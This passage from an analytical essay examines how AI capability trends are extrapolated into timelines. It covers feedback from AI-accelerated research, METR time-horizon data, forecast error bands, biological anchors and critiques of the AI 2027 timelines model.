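The number $k$ sets the strength of the feedback. With $k = 0.1$, each doubling takes roughly 10% less time than the one before. To find how long $X$ doublings take, turn the equation over, so that it gives the time needed for each small step of progress, and add up the steps:

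$$T = \int_0^X \frac{e^{-kx}}{g}\,dx = \frac{1 - e^{-kX}}{gk}$$

As $k$ approaches zero this becomes $X/g$, the ordinary straight-line answer. A negative $k$ describes progress that gets harder faster than AI can help. For ten doublings the formula gives the following waits:

| $k$ | Speed after ten doublings, compared with today | Wait from a 4-month doubling time | Wait from a 7-month doubling time |
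|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.6 times | 52 months | 91 months |
| 0 | same | 40 months | 70 months |
| 0.05 | 1.6 times | 31 months | 55 months |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 25 months | 44 months |
| 0.2 | 7.4 times | 17 months | 30 months |
| 0.3 | 20 times | 13 months | 22 months |

A forecaster who assumes a seven-month doubling time and moderate feedback ($k = 0.1$) expects to wait 44 months, close to the 40 months expected by someone who assumes a four-month doubling time and no feedback. Two forecasters can therefore predict similar dates while disagreeing about both the doubling time and the strength of feedback.

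Feedback makes levels even harder to forecast. If the doubling time today is four months, raising $k$ from 0.10 to 0.12 brings the tenth doubling forward by only two months, but makes the level at month 30 forty times higher.

When $k$ is positive, the wait never exceeds $1/(gk)$, however large $X$ becomes, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. With $k = 0.1$ and a four-month doubling time, that date is 40 months away. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called such curves "unphysical". The project defends them by arguing that an AI which outperforms people on tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. That is a fair point about time horizons, but it doesn't apply to quantities such as chips or money, which can't become infinite. Something will also slow the underlying research before it reaches the infinite speed the formula implies.

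The value of $k$ is poorly known. METR compared several curves with the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025. Steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity on a definite date. This suggests that feedback was absent or too weak to detect. But weak feedback is hard to detect until it has built up, and AI wasn't doing much AI research for most of those years.

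More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), capability scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

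A rough illustration shows how much this range affects a forecast. Suppose the whole acceleration came from feedback and built up over five doublings. A speed-up of 1.1 then gives a $k$ of about 0.02, and a speed-up of 2.9 gives about 0.21. Starting from a four-month doubling time, ten more doublings take 36 months in the first case and 17 in the second. So one company's data from one year, analysed by one team, leaves a roughly twofold range in the forecast time, even if the feedback continues at the same strength. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

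Forecasters' own revisions show the same sensitivity. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved by roughly three to five years, primarily because it changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew on the METR assessment to argue that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That forecast depends mostly on the compounding, since if research speed doubled once and stayed at that level, the remaining time would only halve.

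### Many small steps or one large one

In the seven-month example, the wrong growth rate causes the error, so forecasting the fifth year in one jump doesn't avoid it. Extrapolating across all five years with the same doubling time gives a result that is wrong by the same factor of 86 as making five separate annual projections.

Economists have studied for decades whether to forecast step by step or all at once. An *iterated* forecast uses a model that predicts one month ahead, feeds the prediction back in as though it were data, and repeats. A *direct* forecast uses a separate model for each distance. The model for unemployment in twelve months' time is based on how past unemployment related to unemployment twelve months later, and it makes the prediction in one step.

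If the one-month model leaves something out, the iterated forecast repeats the omission at every step. The direct forecast avoids this, but its estimates from the same data are less precise. Theorists tended to favour direct forecasts because simple one-month models are rarely quite right.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly series about the US economy from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, using only the data a forecaster would have had at the time. They divided the average squared error of the direct forecasts by that of the iterated ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the iterated forecasts, which chain small steps together, were more accurate.

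| Series | Past months in the model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For most of the economy, the iterated forecasts were more accurate, and their advantage grew as they looked further ahead, the opposite of what one would expect if chaining were the main problem. At 24 months, one of the iterated methods had the smallest error for 81% of the series. The differences were mostly modest, though, and average errors differed by only about a tenth even at two years.

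The exceptions were prices, wages and money, for which the direct method was more accurate. These series seem to depend on values from many months earlier, so a model that uses only the previous four months' values omits relevant information, and iterating it repeats the error at each step. Extending the model to twelve months removed nearly all of the direct method's advantage.

Later studies have mostly reached similar conclusions. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, found that iterated forecasts do better with little data and over long horizons, while direct ones may do better when the model misdescribes how one period leads to the next. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the 2006 result as a reason for iterating its standard financial models. Some methods combine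 the two approaches, such as the one in *To See Far, Look Close* (2026), which predicts a block of several periods at once and then iterates the blocks.

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, looked at why the old rule of thumb often fails. The best iterated and direct versions of a linear model are equally good in principle, but either can be more accurate when the model is nonlinear, like the exponential feedback formula above. Repeating a simple nonlinear rule produces more complicated behaviour than the rule has by itself, which can make the forecast more or less accurate. Repetition can also magnify small errors in the estimated rule. When the team trained small neural networks to predict two steps ahead on a standard dataset, the iterated networks were more accurate on average but varied more from one training run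 to the next.

They also found that the direct method works better when measurements are noisy, while iteration works better when the thing measured really does fluctuate. For AI this points towards direct forecasts, since measurements of recent models are very noisy. But a direct forecast five years ahead needs past examples of what happened five years later, and METR's record, which begins in 2019, contains only one complete five-year span and part of a second. Anyone forecasting AI that far ahead therefore has to repeatedly apply a rule for shorter periods.

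The economic results are only a loose guide to year-by-year scenarios. The economists' chains repeated one formula, fitted to at least ten years of monthly data, whereas a scenario writer makes a new judgement at every step and has no past runs of the scenario to learn from. The results do show that forecasting in steps can work. Its accuracy depends on whether the rule for a single step is right, and a scenario in which AI speeds up research depends heavily on a rule that nobody has been able to test for long.

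A more detailed step is not necessarily more accurate, either. The United Nations built its population projections from separate assumptions about births and deaths. Stoto compared them with a simple rule that a region will grow over the next five or ten years at the same rate as over the last five or ten. For total population, the simple rule was at least as accurate, though he could test it only up to ten years ahead.

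### Correcting the chain each year

These errors build up because no one corrects them along the way. A forecaster who replaces the projected level with the actual one each year starts the next year with no inherited error, and one who also revises the growth rate makes a smaller new error that year.

In the seven-month example, suppose one forecaster never looks back, a second resets the level each January, and a third resets the level and also moves the assumed growth rate halfway towards the growth just observed. At the end of each year, the latest forecast is too low by these factors:

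| Year | Never corrects | Resets the level | Resets the level and revises the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 35 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 86 | 2.4 | 1.06 |

The last two columns look so accurate because their forecasts are for only one year ahead. Correction can't improve a five-year forecast before the five years have begun, but it does help with the years that remain. After one year, the third forecaster's new prediction for Year 5 is too low by a factor of about 6, compared with 86 for the original.

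AI forecasters do revise growth rates in this way. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 to date. Someone who started with the historical figure and revised it each year would have moved most of the way from seven months to four.

It is hard to know how far to revise a forecast after a surprising result. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 was already a little above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. When she made it, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The model that made her reconsider came out two and a half months after that model and had a measured horizon of 12 hours. If those measurements are taken literally, the horizon doubled every two months, and a year at that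 rate would multiply it by 64. The jump could also have been due to one good model or a measurement error. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been too conservative, but she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

One more year of data often can't settle whether a surprise was a passing shock or a change in the growth rate. Forecasters who revise the rate after every surprise will follow the noise, but if they dismiss every surprise as a shock, they will repeat the same mistake for years. Estimates of past growth can also change. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, chiefly because the new tasks lowered the scores of some old models and raised those of some recent ones. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the enlarged set, so yearly correction has become less dependable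 just as AI has started to speed up the research.

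## How trend extrapolation works and how far it can be trusted

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure, decides how far back the data should go, picks a type of curve, fits it, extends it, and estimates how wrong the result could be. A computer can fit and extend the curve in a moment, but the first three steps take judgement, and two careful people can choose differently and end up with very different forecasts.

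### Measure, starting date and curve

The choice of measure affects whether progress looks steady or explosive. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a roughly straight line, although both describe many of the same models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can say which picture is right, because AI capability has no unit that, like a degree Celsius, stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale. Claims that progress is accelerating have the same problem, because steady improvement will look like acceleration if a scale's units get easier to gain towards the top.

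Something similar happens on METR's scale, where Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that a model can cross with little real improvement. But the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain the growth since then.

The starting date of the data matters because growth rates change. A long record averages out more noise, but its early years may reflect conditions that no longer apply. METR's doubling time, for example, falls by more than half when the record starts in 2024 instead of 2019.

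METR extends an exponential curve. A natural alternative is an S-shaped curve that levels off at some maximum, since no quantity can double forever. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so, as METR points out, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the maximum. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to the January 2026 version of the data. All four fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster therefore can't tell which curve to extend from a good fit alone, and the error band around any one curve doesn't include the chance that the curve is the wrong type.

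### An error band from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked how well trends had predicted the costs of past technologies, and their results are the best general evidence on how wide the error band should be.

Farmer and Lafond used a *random walk with drift*, in which a quantity changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a surprise whose effect is permanent. The forecast therefore starts from the latest figure. Someone who fits an ordinary line through the data assumes that each year's surprise is temporary, so the forecast starts from the line even if the latest figure is well above it. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short range. Its drawback for AI is that any error in measuring the latest model carries straight into the forecast.

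Suppose the typical yearly surprise is $s$, the forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes, and the forecast is for $h$ years ahead. Then

$$\text{error variance} \approx s^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from not knowing the true growth rate. They are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For a five-year forecast from five past changes, the bracket is 5 + 5 = 10, so half the variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. The typical error is $\sqrt{10}\,s$, or about $3.2s$. If the typical yearly surprise is half a doubling, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of 3. For a ten-year forecast from the same data, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, and uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for two thirds of the variance.

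Even this band is too narrow. The forecaster also has to estimate $s$ from the same few changes, and with only five of them this doubles the variance. Surprises also tend to persist from one year to the next. If half of each year's surprise recurs the following year, Farmer and Lafond's extended formula raises the variance by another 56%. With both corrections, the typical five-year error in the example rises from a factor of 3 to about 7.

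Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*. From each possible past year, they forecast each technology's later costs using only the five latest yearly changes, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Once they had allowed for the spillover, errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts. After they adjusted for how volatile each technology was, the errors for chemicals, computer chips and solar panels followed roughly the same distribution, and extreme misses were no more common than that distribution implied. Some trends broke suddenly, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. The method could therefore give usable odds, such as a chance of roughly 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

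The test slightly favored trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't reliably improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to drop. AI has improved for years, but so had some technologies whose progress later stalled.

In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger surprises. The typical surprise was about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If that held for a time horizon that doubles every seven months, one year's growth would typically be off by a factor of 2.5. This is a very rough guide, since such growth is faster than anything in their data, which cover costs rather than time horizons. Still, it suggests that a single fast year is weak evidence of a new trend.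 If the horizon doubled every four months for a year instead of every seven, it would end the year only 2.4 times as long as expected, which is about the size of a typical surprise.

Forecasters sometimes try to improve their predictions by plotting progress against something closer to its cause than time, such as how much of a product has been made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time for past technologies. The two methods' errors were nearly always in the same direction and of similar size. Plotting AI progress against computing power instead of dates might not improve forecasts much either.

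### The slow trend or the fast one

In early 2025 METR's data supported two different forecasts. METR announced a doubling time of about seven months, based on six years of models. Its report also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that this faster estimate rested on only six data points. Forecasters therefore risked using an outdated growth rate if they relied on the long trend, or mistaking a few good models for a lasting change if they relied on the short one.

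The best model that April was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Extending each trend from o3 to November 2026, 19 months later, gives these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Compared with a 40-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 hours | 3.3 times too low |
| 5 months | 26 hours | 1.6 times too low |
| 4 months | 49 hours | 1.2 times too high |
| 3 months | 148 hours | 3.7 times too high |

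The result comes from METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since o3. The fast trend was right only in the middle of its range. At three months per doubling, its forecast missed by more than the slow trend's did.

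A forecaster who couldn't choose between the two trends in early 2025 could have averaged them, which rarely gives the best forecast but also rarely gives a very bad one. On a logarithmic scale, wrongly trusting the slow trend produces as large an error as wrongly trusting the fast one. If doubling times of seven months and four months seem equally likely, the average of the two growth rates has the smallest expected squared error. That average corresponds to a doubling time of 5.1 months and a forecast of 24 hours, which is too low by a factor of 1.6.

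The slow trend was wrong, but this took a long time to become clear. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. That was closer to the slow trend, which extrapolated from o3 to about 2 hours 45 minutes, than to a four-month doubling time, which gave 3 hours 40 minutes. ryan_greenblatt wrote that month that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by then, 3.5 times the actual figure. A forecaster who checked after four months would have concluded that the slow trend was the better guide, and their forecast for late 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of more than three.

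Then, in January 2026, came version 1.1 of the measurement, for which METR (2026) added new long tasks and measured recent models again. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at exactly 196 days, but a straight line on the logarithmic graph fitted slightly less well than before. The unchanged average concealed how much faster recent growth had been. The leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out in November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. Extending its horizon by a year at each of METR's growth rates gives another test:

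| Data from | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

The forecast from the three-year record came closest to the correct figure of 40 hours. The forecast from the longest record was less than half that figure, and the one from the shortest was more than double it. The best doubling time was again a little over four months.

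The two tests aren't independent, because both use the same result from November 2026. That result is also imprecise, since "about a working week" could mean a range of hours, and it comes from different tasks than the ones METR used to measure o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. These problems are too small to explain the slow trend's error. Extended from o3, the slow trend predicts a horizon of about 12 hours in November 2026, well short of a working week.

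*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Once that was a sizeable share of all their computing, it could not keep growing faster than the total. The argument is sensible, and the prediction still has a year to come true, but the 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown so far.

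### Has the trend broken again?

The ECI offers a partly separate check, because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability, including the ECI, for a change in growth and found that several had clearly accelerated around the time of the first *reasoning models* in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

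By September 2026, according to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Two models beat this trend in November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A line that rises 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 reaches between 167 and 168 in November 2026, so the new models were five or six months ahead of the trend. One good model can add about that many points, so the gap isn't enough to establish a new growth rate, although two companies did beat the trend within days of each other.

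METR's assessment of Anthropic was a more direct test for a break. According to Bot Mutiny, a METR team worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also examined released and unreleased models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It estimated that growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which means Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

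The evidence for a break is weaker than a 95% confidence interval starting at 1.5 would normally suggest, because the interval applies to only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates as low as 1.1, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes recent scores less informative.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, in which case part of the 1.9 comes from scores catching up with ability. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case its scores are a better guide to real progress. Public data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

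A sudden jump can also look like faster growth. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models. By Anthropic's own figures, it scored 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later release from the older Opus family, scored only about one point above. The new family may have raised scores once, with growth then continuing as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

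The two explanations can also be combined. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, and found that this matched the data quite well. An informal redrawing is weak evidence, but whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly matters for forecasts. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. Over two years, a single jump of 6 points followed by the earlier rate would add 36 points, while a lasting rate of 29 would add 58.

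Outsiders can't investigate much further because of Anthropic's redactions. But METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. Almost every version of the analysis shows some acceleration, but its size is too uncertain to treat 1.9 times the old growth rate as the new trend.

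### Errors in the measurements

Trend extrapolation assumes that the measurements are good enough to show a trend. METR usually takes a task's length to be the average time of the people who completed it, and treats that figure as exact. ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalysed the data without this assumption. Counting people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time hardly changed in either case.

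If every human time is too short by the same proportion, every horizon is too short by that proportion too. On a logarithmic graph, this moves the whole line down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones does change the slope. As AIs improve, their horizons depend on longer and longer tasks, and in version 1.1 METR had timed human completions for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the lengths of the rest. If these estimates made the horizon in November 2026 twice as long as it should be, but the figure for o3 was right, the true horizon would be 20 hours and the doubling time since o3 would be 5.5 months instead of 4.3. The slope would also change if the people who did the harder tasks were more skilled, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

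Mistakes in the analysis also tend to affect recent models most. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in fitting its success curves. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. A 20% cut equals only about five or six weeks of growth at a four-month doubling time, but it shows that the newest points, which matter most for detecting a change in trend, are also the least reliable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that led Cotra to revisit her forecast, spans more than a year of growth at the latest doubling time.

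Even a precise time horizon could measure the wrong thing. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and AIs did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that can't be scored automatically, and those parts may delay automation even if the horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling.

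Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap in figures from AI companies. He estimated recent models' 80% time horizons from their ECI scores and compared them with the length of tasks the models could handle in real work inside OpenAI and Google. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR, because he used estimates rather than METR's measurements and the companies' work is much messier than METR's tasks. The 80% horizons are also disputed, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates they are off by about a factor of ten. But METR itself has found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, so some gap is real.

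If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would follow the same trend about 18 months behind, since a factor of 33 is five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated one. Four months of data from one company can't establish that. If he is right, real work has a longer doubling time, and the delay grows the further ahead one forecasts.

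## Turning a trend into a date for transformative AI

A trend line gives a value for every date, but forecasters have to look outside the data to decide what value would let an AI company do without its programmers. The threshold for transformative AI is even harder to choose. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can predict dates years apart because they chose different thresholds.

### How long a time horizon is long enough?

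When Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder (AC) from three years of human work to one, he removed $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings, or about six months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold a year, so making the threshold ten times higher adds a year.

Forecasters disagree by several zeros. The last two columns below count the months from the day the 80% horizon reaches one month of work.

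| Required horizon | Who proposed it | Wait at a steady 3.6-month doubling time | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 months | A co-author of the AI 2027 timelines model | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 year | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 13 months | 11 months |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 19 months | 15 months |
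| 10 years | Lifland, in the AI 2027 timelines model | 25 months | 19 months |
| 125 years | Lifland, December 2025 | 38 months | 24 months |

The thresholds don't all refer to quite the same milestone, since the AI 2027 model forecast the superhuman coder, an older and harder one. Even so, the dates they imply differ by over three years at the recent pace, and would differ by over six at a seven-month doubling time.

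Lifland set his threshold high to make up for the tidiness of METR's tasks. The physicist, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering has done only ten years of it, so an AI that is reliable on ten-year tasks already beats anyone alive. He suspected that a one-month threshold would be enough. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). If the average employee leaves an AI company within a year, then a chain of people who each work on the problem for less than a year is already doing valuable research.

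A forecast that extrapolates a trend to a date implies a threshold, even if it doesn't name one. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* suggested a median of about three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), based on tenfold yearly growth. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Three years of tenfold growth would raise that to about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, which is the threshold the forecast implies.

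### Why some forecasters bend the line

The last column of the table assumes a faster-than-exponential curve, on which a high threshold delays the forecast date much less than it would on an exponential. This may be why a threshold like 125 years seems reasonable to forecasters who use such a curve.

A toy model that one of the AI Futures Project's authors recommended shows how a time horizon could become infinite. In it, work improves with the time spent on it. A human's work after $t$ hours has quality $h_0 + ht$, and an AI's has $a_0 + at$. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but the human gains more from each extra hour. The time horizon is the point where the human catches up:

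$$t^* = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a}$$

If the AI starts 10 points ahead and the human gains 5 points an hour, an AI that gains 4 points an hour has a horizon of 10 hours. At 4.5 points an hour the horizon is 20 hours, and at 4.9 it is 100. At 5 points an hour the human never catches up, so raising the AI's rate of learning by a quarter takes its horizon from 10 hours to infinity.

The physicist replied that real performance levels off, so straight lines are the wrong starting point. He added that chess programs far surpass grandmasters but don't solve infinitely long puzzles. The author answered that curved lines give the same qualitative result. That seems right, but the toy model doesn't show when the two rates will meet, which a forecast needs.

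A lower threshold on a straight line can give the same date as a higher one on a bending line. With the table's figures, the bending line reaches a three-year horizon when the straight line reaches about a year and a half. The author accepted this as a reasonable alternative, and the project's model has a setting for it.

### Biological anchors

Before anyone measured time horizons, forecasters used the human brain's computing power as their threshold. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when computers would match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then revised this to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, although Moravec's first date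 passed without AGI.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 asked instead how much computation it would take to *train* a brain-like system. It had four parts:

- the computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020
- how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement
- how quickly computing would get cheaper
- how much money developers would be willing to spend

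Cotra used biological anchors to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Some combined the brain's computing power with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors, combined them into a distribution and worked out when developers would be able to afford the training run. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

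By 2026 few forecasters still found that date plausible, and in his retrospective Alexander examined which part of the forecast had been wrong. Cotra's spending and hardware forecasts had been close. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold.

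Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and physical computation accounts for the rest. Physical computation grew about 3.6-fold a year. Her figures imply only 2.8-fold, partly because she left out the growing length of training runs. If training a transformative model took a trillion times more effective compute than developers had, they would need 22 years to reach it at her rate and 12 at the actual rate.

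Her 30% came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower, because nobody could yet train one and optimise for it directly, so she roughly doubled the halving time. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Even without her adjustment, a 16-month halving time gives growth of only 68% a year, which would still have been too low.

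Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this early and objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. Alexander reports that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

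The strange anchors that attracted most of the criticism had little effect on the result. The high and low ones roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning hours to days ahead, barely changes the result. As with time horizons, the growth rate mattered much more than the level.

Cotra's estimate of how efficient algorithms were in 2020 is also somewhat doubtful. It put them at about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, reports a reader's objection that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate of 30% a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 190 in 20 years, so an estimate that would have been the same in 2000 as in 2020 could be off by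 a factor nearly as large as the 300 it gives.

Alexander finds the episode encouraging, because correcting the inputs largely fixes the forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's version gives 2030. This is a fair defence of the model's structure, but the evidence for 2030 is that other forecasters now agree with it, and they could all be wrong. One of Alexander's readers suspected, though there's no way to check, that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if a better figure for algorithms had produced a date that sounded absurd in 2020.

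### The curve behind AI 2027

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* based its threshold on software tasks instead of brains. In one of its two methods, the forecasters started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then extended the trend to the horizon they required for a superhuman coder. They gave about 40% of the weight each to exponential growth and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then moved the resulting date earlier to account for AI speeding up research.

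In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. His main target was the bending curve. Its doubling times add up to a finite total:

$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, it returned a negative number with an imaginary part. To see how little the data matter on such a curve, take Lifland's ten-year threshold, about 20,000 working hours, and start from two very different horizons:

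| Starting horizon | Wait with steady doublings | Wait with the bending curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that is 60 billion times less capable by this measure would arrive only eight months later. A Reddit user made the same change in the project's full simulation, which also includes steady growth and uncertain inputs. The most likely date was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

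The forecasters had also given the 10% figure no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They gave several reasons to expect the curve to bend. One was that growing from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than growing from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, since an amateur can get through a week-long job with tutorials but a year-long one requires experience. Another was that growth had recently sped up, but he pointed out that many other curves would fit this equally well. A third was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. He showed that this was evidence against a bending curve, because earlier releases make progress look faster than it is.

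The authors dropped the argument about release delays. They agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter didn't show their model's typical path, and said it was plausible that they should remove one benchmark from their second method. They paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, and Lifland's revised version let the 10% figure vary. But they kept the faster-than-exponential curve, mainly because of the argument about infinite horizons.

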